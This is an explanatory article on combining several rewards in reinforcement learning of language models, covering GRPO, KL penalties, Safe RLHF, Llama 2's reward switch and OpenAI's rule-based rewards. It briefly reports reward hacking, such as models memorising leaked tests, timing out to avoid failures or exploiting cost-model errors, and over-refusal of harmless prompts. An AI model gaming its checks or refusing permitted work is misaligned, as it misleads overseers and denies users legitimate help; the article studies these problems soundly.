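# Combining several rewards in the reinforcement learning of language models

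## How a language model is trained on more than one reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own outputs, whereas supervised training gives it examples to copy. In each round, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. Each sampled response is called a rollout, and its score is the reward. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after pretraining the model on a large body of text and fine-tuning it on example answers.

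Developers usually want more than one thing from a language model's response. A programming assistant's code should pass its tests, but the answer should also be readable and harmless, and no single measurement covers all three. The training update normally takes one number per rollout or per token, so developers have to decide how to combine several scores into that number, and their decision changes what the model learns.

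### From a score to an update

The simplest rule, the policy gradient, moves the parameters in the direction that raises each rollout's log-probability, in proportion to its reward. On its own this is very noisy. If all rewards are positive, the algorithm pushes up the probability of every rollout it samples. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt, and call the difference the advantage. The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that a baseline does not change the average update if it does not depend on the chosen token, because probabilities sum to one.

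Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second model of about the policy's size to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced it with something cheaper, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

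Every token of rollout i receives the same advantage. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (Some implementations divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which changes the size of these figures but not their signs.) The algorithm also clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. *DeepSeekMath* raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, using about 144,000 questions with 64 rollouts each.

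If all four answers are wrong or all four are correct, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, so implementers add a small constant to it, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, and the advantage is then zero. Generating such a group takes as much compute as generating any other, but the policy learns nothing about the task from it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout, and Wang and colleagues describe similar filters in the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral.

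Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale of the differences between rewards, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A verifier that outputs only 0 or 1 cannot produce such small differences, but a learned score produces them constantly, and a difference of 0.01 may well be noise.

### What the rewards measure, and what they miss

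A verifier decides whether a response is correct, usually by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Its score is the hardest of the rewards to dispute, but it covers only the answer or the test results, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning scores 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also reports that models memorise test cases that have leaked into the training data, and that some learn to write programs that time out when a timeout does not count as a failure. A 0-or-1 score can also be too sparse for a hard task. One remedy is partial credit, as in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), where the reward for code is the fraction of tests passed.

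A reward model scores qualities that no program can check. Developers collect pairs of responses, ask people or another model which is better, and fit the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts the preference. The labels are noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two earlier projects. A worse problem is that the reward model is trained on a fixed set of responses, and reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses unlike them, where the scores are least reliable.

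A rubric reward scores a response against written criteria, commonly with a language model as judge. The criteria make the score easier to inspect than a bare preference, but their writer can leave out something relevant, and the judge can misapply them. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, the judge scores some creative writing on several such criteria. For other prompts, it compares the response with a reference text and gives 1 for better, 0.5 for comparable and 0 for worse.

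All of these are usually outcome rewards, given once for the finished response. A process reward scores each step of the reasoning, so the policy gets feedback on where a solution went wrong. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a learned model scores every step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. The step scores have the faults of any learned score, and a step can be valid without bringing the solution closer.

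Format and length rewards are simple rules that take little compute, such as checking whether the required tags are present or whether the response is under 4,000 tokens. These checks are accurate but narrow. A model can learn to produce the right format with the wrong content, so the *Hitchhiker's Guide* advises developers never to use a format reward without a correctness reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits format rewards on the ground that they can hinder exploration. A length reward counts padding and necessary work the same way.

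### The KL penalty, and why added rewards multiply

Many recipes charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and response y the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

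where β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the policy that maximises it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy π* maximizes the objective because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*, and a divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. A reward term that depends only on the prompt does not change π*, because dividing by Z(x) cancels it.

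Now let r be the sum of two rewards, r₁ and r₂. Since exp((r₁ + r₂)/β) = exp(r₁/β) · exp(r₂/β), each reward multiplies the probability of a response by its own factor. If β = 0.5, one point of reward multiplies a response's probability by e², about 7.4, before rescaling. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each of which can earn one point for helpfulness and one for safety.

| Response | Reference policy | Optimum, helpfulness only | Optimum, both rewards |
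|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, unsafe | 60% | 90.5% | 66.7% |
| Unhelpful, safe | 20% | 4.1% | 22.2% |
| Helpful and safe | 1% | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| Neither | 19% | 3.9% | 2.9% |

The safety reward lowers the probability of the unsafe response from 90.5% to 66.7%. That is still higher than before any training, because the response's point for helpfulness makes up for its missing point for safety. Doubling the weight on safety lowers the probability to 22.6%, but the safe and useless response gains the most, reaching 55.8%. The good response gains less because it started with too low a probability. Korbak and colleagues point out that one can instead impose a strict requirement by multiplying the reference policy by 0 for forbidden responses and by 1 for the rest, which gives a forbidden response zero probability however helpful it is.

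The formula is exact for raw rewards but only a guide to GRPO. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change GRPO's advantages, but in the formula it has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Several recent recipes, including OLMo 3 and Magistral, also drop the KL term so that the policy can explore more freely. Korbak and colleagues show that without this term, the optimum puts all the probability on whichever response has the highest total reward, even when the reward is perfect. Real training stops well short of that point, so the number of steps matters as much as the weights.

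### Weighted sums and gates

Rewards are usually combined in a weighted sum, also called scalarisation: R = w₁r₁ + … + w_n r_n, with weights that the developer fixes in advance. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the training of Kimi k1.5 combined a verifier, a reward model and a length reward with an explicit weight. In general no policy maximises every reward at once, so the weights express a compromise. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) names three faults of the method: it is sensitive to the rewards' scales, the scores may not be calibrated to one another, and the updates for conflicting preferences interfere. As an example of the first fault, if a reward model's scores run from −5 to 5 and a verifier gives 0 or 1, then with equal weights the reward model accounts for most of the differences in total reward within a group of responses.

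Gating counts one reward only if another has reached a threshold. In *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), r_k keeps its value if r_l ≥ t and is set to 0 otherwise. For example, a group of four rollouts might be scored for correctness and format, one point each. The first has both, the second is correct but badly formatted, the third is wrong but well formatted, and the fourth has neither. The plain sums are 2, 1, 1, 0, and the GRPO advantages are 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41. The second and third rollouts both get an advantage of 0, although only the second is correct. If format counts only for correct answers, the totals become 2, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90, so training makes the well-formatted wrong answer less likely. The drawback is that format adds nothing to the reward until the model produces correct answers, and a group without any gives no training signal.

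Other rules rank the rewards in strict order of priority, rescale each reward within the group before adding them together (per-reward normalisation), or maximise one reward while keeping another within a limit.

### Several estimates of one quality

Two rewards can disagree because they measure different things, or because they measure the same thing and at least one does so badly. For the second case, researchers train several reward models for the same quality, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for language models. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), its cautious ways of combining the scores were to take the lowest one or to penalise variance among them.

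Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of a model that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries or dialogue responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Ensembles of five did better than single models, and the improvement was larger when the members had different pretraining seeds. Even with ensembles, policies tuned for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants tuned for helpfulness fell into formulaic layouts. Combining the scores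 did not fix these problems because every member of the ensemble had the same weakness.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If J judges have errors of variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If five judges' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.6σ², the same as for 1.67 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Agreement among the judges doesn't prove them right, either. Afrin and Shihab show that an error shared by all the judges produces exactly the same scores as a real difference in the response's quality, so only an outside check, such as a verifier, can expose it.

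Averaging makes sense for an ensemble because its members all estimate the same true value. Helpfulness and safety are different quantities, so averaging them sets how much of one can be traded for the other. One can measure how often such rewards conflict by computing an advantage for each reward separately and counting the rollouts where the signs differ. In the example above, they differ in two of the four rollouts. *GD²PO* (2026) found such conflicts in every model and task it examined. The patterns over time varied, and the conflict between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training. *GPDPO* (2026) reports a method with fewer conflicts than GRPO and a higher correctness reward late in training (1.63 against 1.42), but this comes from a single representative run, which is too little to show that the conflicts held GRPO back.

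### Four ways in which a mixture goes wrong

Papers on multi-reward training often say that naively mixing rewards fails. This can refer to at least four different problems, and a fix for one won't necessarily help with the others.

Training may collapse, meaning that the optimisation itself breaks down. Either a reward that had been rising falls, or the policy loses its variety and repeats itself. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on correctness and length. After about 400 of 500 steps, its correctness reward began to decline while its longest responses grew sharply, which they call a partial collapse. Unlike a fall in reward, a loss of variety may not show in the training curves, so researchers also track the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are.

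A model may learn an easy reward at the expense of a hard one. In the same experiment, the length reward came close to its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped as it rose. With a larger model, cutting the weight on length to three quarters or a half barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Part of the reason may be that when a group has no correct answer, only the length reward varies, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels its weight. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the weights also had little effect under Liu and colleagues' own method, which normalises each reward separately before applying the weights.

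Reward hacking is harder to see because every curve in the training log may be rising while the quality the reward was meant to measure is not. Detecting it requires a measure not used in training. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic that split the preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained policies against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward. A short wrong answer that earns a length reward is a different problem, because the reward measured length correctly but displaced correctness.

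Finally, the mixture may do no better than its best single signal. Training still runs normally, but the extra reward adds work without improving the result. Checking for this requires training on each signal alone with the same data and compute, then judging all the policies by the same outside measure. Comparing two ways of mixing doesn't show whether either beats a single signal. Adding a reward can also make the result worse. *A First-Principles Derivation* cites a training report's observation that a weak reward for one capability can disrupt training across domains.

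## Helpfulness under a safety constraint: Safe RLHF

It is hard to know in advance what fixed weight on safety will make a model safe enough. It is often easier to decide how much harm is tolerable and let training find the weight. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) took this approach with a chat model, training it to be as helpful as possible while limiting the average harmfulness of its responses. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, meaning that the helpfulness and harmfulness scores come from models fitted to people's preferences. The work predates GRPO and uses PPO.

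### Separate labels for help and harm

In conventional RLHF, annotators say which of two responses is better overall. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the request more closely but a refusal is safer, so each annotator has to decide which matters more. Dai and colleagues asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses once for each quality. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

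The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Rankings alone would not support a limit, because they only fix the differences between scores, and adding 10 to every score leaves the differences unchanged. The loss for each pair therefore includes the safety labels as well:

$$-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)-\log\sigma(s_wC_w)-\log\sigma(s_lC_l)$$

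Here C_w is the cost of the more harmful response, C_l is the cost of the other, s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The last two terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so zero marks the boundary. If the model were perfectly calibrated, a cost of −3 would mean a 4.7% chance of a harmful label. On test data, the first round's cost model put 95.6% of responses on the correct side of zero, compared with about 85% for the cost models of the two later rounds.

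### From a limit to a multiplier

Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement strictly, so that every response to every prompt should have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, and they limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le b$$

This is a weaker requirement, because very safe responses can make up for harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of +15, the average is −3 and the policy meets a limit of −3.

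The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable price λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-b)$$

This is the same problem because, for each policy, λ is chosen to make the expression as small as possible. If the policy's average cost is over the limit, raising λ lowers the expression indefinitely, so that policy cannot give the maximum. If the cost is under the limit, the smallest value comes from λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The policy that gives the maximum is therefore the most helpful one within the limit.

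Training alternates between two updates. PPO first improves the policy, using an advantage that is, apart from clipping,

$$A=\frac{A^{R}-\lambda A^{C}}{1+\lambda}$$

where A^R and A^C are the advantages for reward and cost. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the update from growing with the multiplier. The algorithm then adjusts the multiplier itself:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-b)$$

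C̄_k is a moving average of recent costs and α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive.

The third round of training had a limit of −3, a starting multiplier of 1 and α = 0.04. With those settings and invented costs, the multiplier changes as follows.

| Step | Average cost | Excess over the limit | λ in use | λ after the update |
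|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | 1.41 | 1.26 |

Suppose the policy can give two answers to some prompt, a risky one with reward 5 and cost 1, and a cautious one with reward −1 and cost −4. Their combined scores, R − λC, are equal at λ = 1.2. At step 1 the update favours the risky answer, and from step 2 onwards it favours the cautious one. If the average cost stays at −5 for one more step, λ drops to 1.14 and the update favours the risky answer again.

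### Why the multiplier can oscillate

In the table, the multiplier is highest at step 4, when the cost has already fallen below the limit, because it has accumulated the excesses of steps 1 to 3. It takes several steps of low cost to come down, and during those steps the policy keeps becoming more cautious than it needs to be. Once the multiplier is low, the policy becomes less cautious than it should be, and the cost can climb past the limit before the multiplier has risen again. Averaging the cost over recent batches removes noise but adds to the delay.

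*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes the usual update as a controller that responds only to the sum of past errors. The paper adds a term for the current excess, which speeds up the response and damps the swings, and a term for rising cost, which can act before the policy breaks the limit.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that alternating updates of this kind guarantee only that the averages of the policy and the multipliers over training approach the solution, and only under simplifying assumptions. The values at individual steps can keep fluctuating, and developers deploy the policy from a particular step. They also report that the problem is worst for limits in the middle of a reward's range. This makes sense, since an easy limit lets the multiplier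 fall towards zero and an unreachable one keeps it high, while the policy can repeatedly cross a limit in between. In their experiments, they bounded the multipliers and used little momentum when updating them, because multipliers otherwise stayed high for too long after the policy had met a constraint.

### What the constraint adds to a weighted sum

Once λ stops changing, the policy is maximising a weighted sum, R − λC. With a KL penalty, the exponential formula from the previous section gives the optimal policy for each λ, with R − λC as the reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to reduce the constrained problem to a search for a single number, λ. The search minimises a function of λ whose slope is the limit minus the expected cost, so it should raise λ whenever the expected cost exceeds the limit.

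In the four-response example from the previous section, one point for helpfulness and one for safety left an unsafe but helpful response with 66.7% of the probability. If the developer instead requires that at most 10% of responses be unsafe, the search arrives at a weight of 2.51 on safety. The resulting policy is unsafe 10% of the time, safe but unhelpful 65.7% of the time, and both helpful and safe 24.3% of the time. A developer who had fixed the weight at 2.51 from the start would have reached the same policy.

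So in this setting, a weighted sum can produce any policy that the constraint can. The constraint's advantage is that training finds the weight, which is useful in practice because the right weight depends on the scale of the reward model, on the prompts and on how far the policy has already moved. If a retrained reward model gives scores twice as large, the old weight on cost is too low, while the old limit keeps its meaning. But the developer still has to choose the limit, and a limit of −3 on a learned score is not much easier to interpret than a weight.

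### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. They ran the procedure three times, collecting new responses and labels and training new reward and cost models in each round. From the second round on, researchers also wrote adversarial prompts to expose remaining weaknesses. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

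On the evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. When GPT-4 judged instead, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

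These figures reflect the whole procedure, though, and much more than the multiplier changed between the first model and the last. Two side experiments suggest that the labels and the cost model account for part of the gain. In one, Dai and colleagues had annotators compare the first round's responses by a single overall preference, then trained on those preferences with conventional RLHF. Helpfulness rose, but harmlessness improved much less. In the other, they used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness again improved much less.

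The closest test of the multiplier compares it with fixed weights. Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with Alpaca-7B's. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF did better than both.

The result is a little puzzling, because a constrained optimum is also the optimum of some weighted sum. The right weight may have lain between the values tried, or changing the weight may have helped during a training run that stopped well short of any optimum, for instance by emphasizing safety early and reducing that emphasis once the policy was within the limit. The KL penalty may also have contributed at the extreme weights. Safe RLHF splits this penalty between the reward and the cost so that it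 stays the same after the division by 1 + λ. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary penalty without that division, a weight of 100 made it almost negligible beside the cost, and the policy could drift much further from the reference model. At a weight of 1 the two setups are equivalent, so this cannot explain the advantage there. Retraining with ν fixed at the value the multiplier had settled on would separate the benefit of finding the right weight from the benefit of changing it during training.

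### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

Meta, in *Llama 2* (2023), also trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, but combined them with a rule that selects one score for each response. If S is the safety score and H the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the score for response y to prompt x is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}S & \text{if } S<0.15 \text{ or } x \text{ is tagged as a safety prompt}\\ H & \text{in all other cases}\end{cases}$$ Meta then stretched the chosen score with the logit function, which reverses the squashing into that range, standardised it and subtracted a KL penalty.

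The rule needs no multiplier, so nothing can oscillate, and the safety score takes priority wherever the rule detects a risk. Its protection therefore depends on how well it detects risk. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If a missed response answers an untagged prompt, the policy is scored only on the response's helpfulness.

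The formula also has odd consequences. On an untagged prompt, a very helpful response with H = 0.9 scores 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, so a tiny error in the safety model can change the update greatly. A flagged response can outscore a safe one, as when the flagged response has S = 0.14 and the safe one is useless, with H = 0.05. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, so the score distinguishes a curt refusal from a considerate one only if the safety model happened to learn the difference. OpenAI's later rule-based rewards set out written criteria for this distinction.

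The case for two models rests on their accuracy. The safety model picked the preferred response in 64.5% of safety comparisons and 56.2% of helpfulness comparisons, while the helpfulness model's figures were 62.8% and 63.2%, respectively. Specialisation therefore mattered much more for judging helpfulness than safety. *Llama 2*'s comparisons with other chat models test the complete training recipe, so they provide little evidence about the switching rule.

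### Limits on the rewards themselves

Safe RLHF maximizes the helpfulness score while limiting the cost. This is risky if the helpfulness model is unreliable at high scores. Moskovitz and colleagues use constraints to address this problem. They define a proxy point as the value of a reward beyond which further increases lower the true quality.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured overlap in wording with the line a person had written, and the other checked whether the response had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used the average of six other text measures, three for wording and three for diversity, as a proxy for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone without a KL penalty, this quality score rose and then fell.

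They then pooled the measurements from all these runs and fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards together. The highest point of the surface was not at the two proxy points found separately. Limits that are right for each reward alone can be too high for the pair, as a made-up example shows. Let a and b be the amounts by which training has raised two rewards, and let quality be a + b − (a² + b² + ab), where the ab term means that raising either reward does some of the same damage. With b at 0, quality peaks at a = 0.5, where it is 0.25. Raising both rewards to 0.5 also gives 0.25, so raising the second reward has added nothing. The peak is at a = b = 1/3, where quality is 0.33.

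Moskovitz and colleagues used the proxy points as targets. Their most successful method, which they call ξ-PPO, reverses the roles in Safe RLHF by making closeness to the original model the objective and the rewards the constraints:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_i]=\theta_i \text{ for each reward } i$$

Here π₀ is the model before training and θᵢ is the target for reward i. Because the constraints are equalities, a multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes down a reward that exceeds its target. In the experiments, the targets were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

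This method gave the best quality at the end of training, slightly ahead of a version that required the rewards only to reach their targets. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers chose those weights using ten preliminary runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. When training ran three times as long, the constrained policy was also more stable than the one with fixed weights. A weighted sum has no stopping point, so its best weights depend on the length of the run. A third constrained version, which maximised the sum of the rewards while keeping each below its limit, did worse, and the researchers suspect that its unstable multipliers caused this.

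The results of varying the targets fit the claim that the benefit comes from stopping each reward at the right place. Targets 10% lower gave faster early progress but lower final quality, and targets 10% higher let the policy overshoot and lose quality. Targets from the joint surface worked better than those found separately.

They also argue that fixing the weights at the optimal multipliers need not lead training to the solution. Without a KL penalty, the solution may require a mixture of responses, say 70% of one and 30% of another. The two responses have the same combined score at the optimal multipliers, so every mixture of them scores the same under fixed weights, whereas a moving multiplier keeps correcting the proportions. With a KL penalty, the objective has a single optimum for each weight, so this problem disappears.

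The evidence comes from one small model and two rewards, and the researchers chose a quality measure that would produce overoptimisation and did not try to match human judgement. The method also needs access to the true quality during development. The researchers reduced the computation needed by searching for targets within a single run of double length. This gave good results, but the region of achievable targets was small enough that the search may have started near a good answer.

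### Constrained methods since 2024

Later work mostly keeps the constrained objective and changes how training enforces it. *The Perfect Blend* (2024) added constraints to training on many tasks at once, on the grounds that people usually tune reward weights by intuition and the results do not generalise.

Some newer methods try to avoid a moving multiplier during reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost of a batch is over the limit. In the idealised problem, this penalty gives the same optimum as the constraint as long as it is larger than the multiplier that solves the constrained problem. In the four-response example, any penalty above 2.51 would work. When the average cost is close to the limit, however, the penalty may switch on and off from one batch to the next.

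*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the moving multiplier but builds on direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. Starting from a model already trained with λ fixed at 2, the adaptive version needed only 20 more steps with 16 examples each. The multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and fell afterwards, as intended. A looser limit made responses more helpful but less harmless. The researchers chose a limit of 1.495 because it balanced the two well, and choosing a limit this way is much the same work as tuning a weight.

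*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the constraint while the model is generating responses. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that process images as well as text, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than the methods it is compared with. Instability remains a common complaint, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* gives it as one reason for abandoning combined rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues' method has also become a baseline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reimplements it with a single learned reward model and uses the most cautious proxy point from several runs.

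Much of this research still depends on the models that Dai and colleagues released. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on the Safe RLHF objective with a policy of only 70 million parameters, scored by Dai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation. If a policy has learned to exploit errors in the cost model, evaluating it with that model will wrongly count those responses as safe.

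## Written rules added to a reward model: OpenAI's rule-based rewards and later rubrics

Safe RLHF's cost model learned what counts as harmful from annotators' labels. If a developer later changes what its chatbot should refuse, or how, annotators have to replace those labels. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead wrote the rules down, had a language model check each response against them, and added the result to the score of an ordinary reward model.

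OpenAI's researchers had run into two problems with human labels. When annotators ranked replies to messages about self-harm, some favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. And the first policy trained on human safety labels refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the preference data included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The safety labels made up 1% of that model's training data. The researchers corrected the data by hand before using it as a baseline.

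### From a policy to a score

The method starts from two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories, separating, for example, a request for criminal advice from a request to summarise a news story about a crime. The behaviour policy assigns each category a type of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used for requests about self-harm, also acknowledges the user's emotional state. The model should comply with all other requests.

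Researchers break the desired behaviour into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grader model judges each proposition, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is used as a numerical feature. Language models are better at answering these narrow questions than at scoring a response against a long policy. On a set of 518 hand-labelled responses, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%. Rules also group the propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed, and the class probabilities are also used as features.

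If φᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ its weight, the total reward for response c to prompt p is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where R_rm is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a response with the disallowed content. They then minimised the average of

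$$\max\bigl(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr)$$

over all pairs in which response a should rank above response b. This loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. With about 20 weights for each type of response, the fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. Safe RLHF adjusts its weight on harm during reinforcement learning to meet a limit, whereas this method fixes the weights beforehand to reproduce a ranking.

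### A worked refusal

Suppose a user asks for working ransomware. This example uses invented scores, probabilities and weights, and only three features: refusing (weight 1), judgmental language (weight −1.6) and disallowed content (weight −3).

| Response | Reward model | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 1.37 |
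| Refusal with a lecture | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.49 | 0.31 |
| The ransomware | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −2.88 | −0.88 |

On helpfulness alone, the response with the ransomware scores highest and the ideal refusal lowest. Adding the rule term reverses the order and puts each response more than one point above the next, so the loss is zero for all three pairs.

The two terms are still added, so a high helpfulness score can outweigh the rules. If the reward model gave the ransomware response 4.5, its total would be 1.62 and training would favour it over the refusal. The fit guarantees the right order only for the responses used in fitting, and during reinforcement learning the policy may produce others with higher helpfulness scores.

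### Safety against over-refusal

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of a size comparable to GPT-4. One was trained only on helpfulness data, another also on human safety labels, and the third with the rule term and example responses that a model had generated to fit the rules. Researchers on the team judged responses without knowing which policy had produced them. Automated tests used unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and harmless prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

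| Policy | Safe, human evaluation | Harmless prompts not refused, human evaluation | Safe, WildChat | Harmless prompts not refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Rule term | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

Mu and colleagues' main measure is the F1 score, which combines the first two columns. It was 97.1 for the rules, 91.7 for human labels and 95.8 for helpfulness data alone. The rules' lead over helpfulness data alone is small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The gain in safety is much larger on WildChat, but the WildChat figures in the table come from the same propositions as the training reward. Measured with Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, the gain was 9.5 points, from 85.7% to 95.2%. Human labels still gave the safest policy, and a better-balanced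 set of labels might have caused fewer needless refusals. All three policies scored similarly on four general capability tests.

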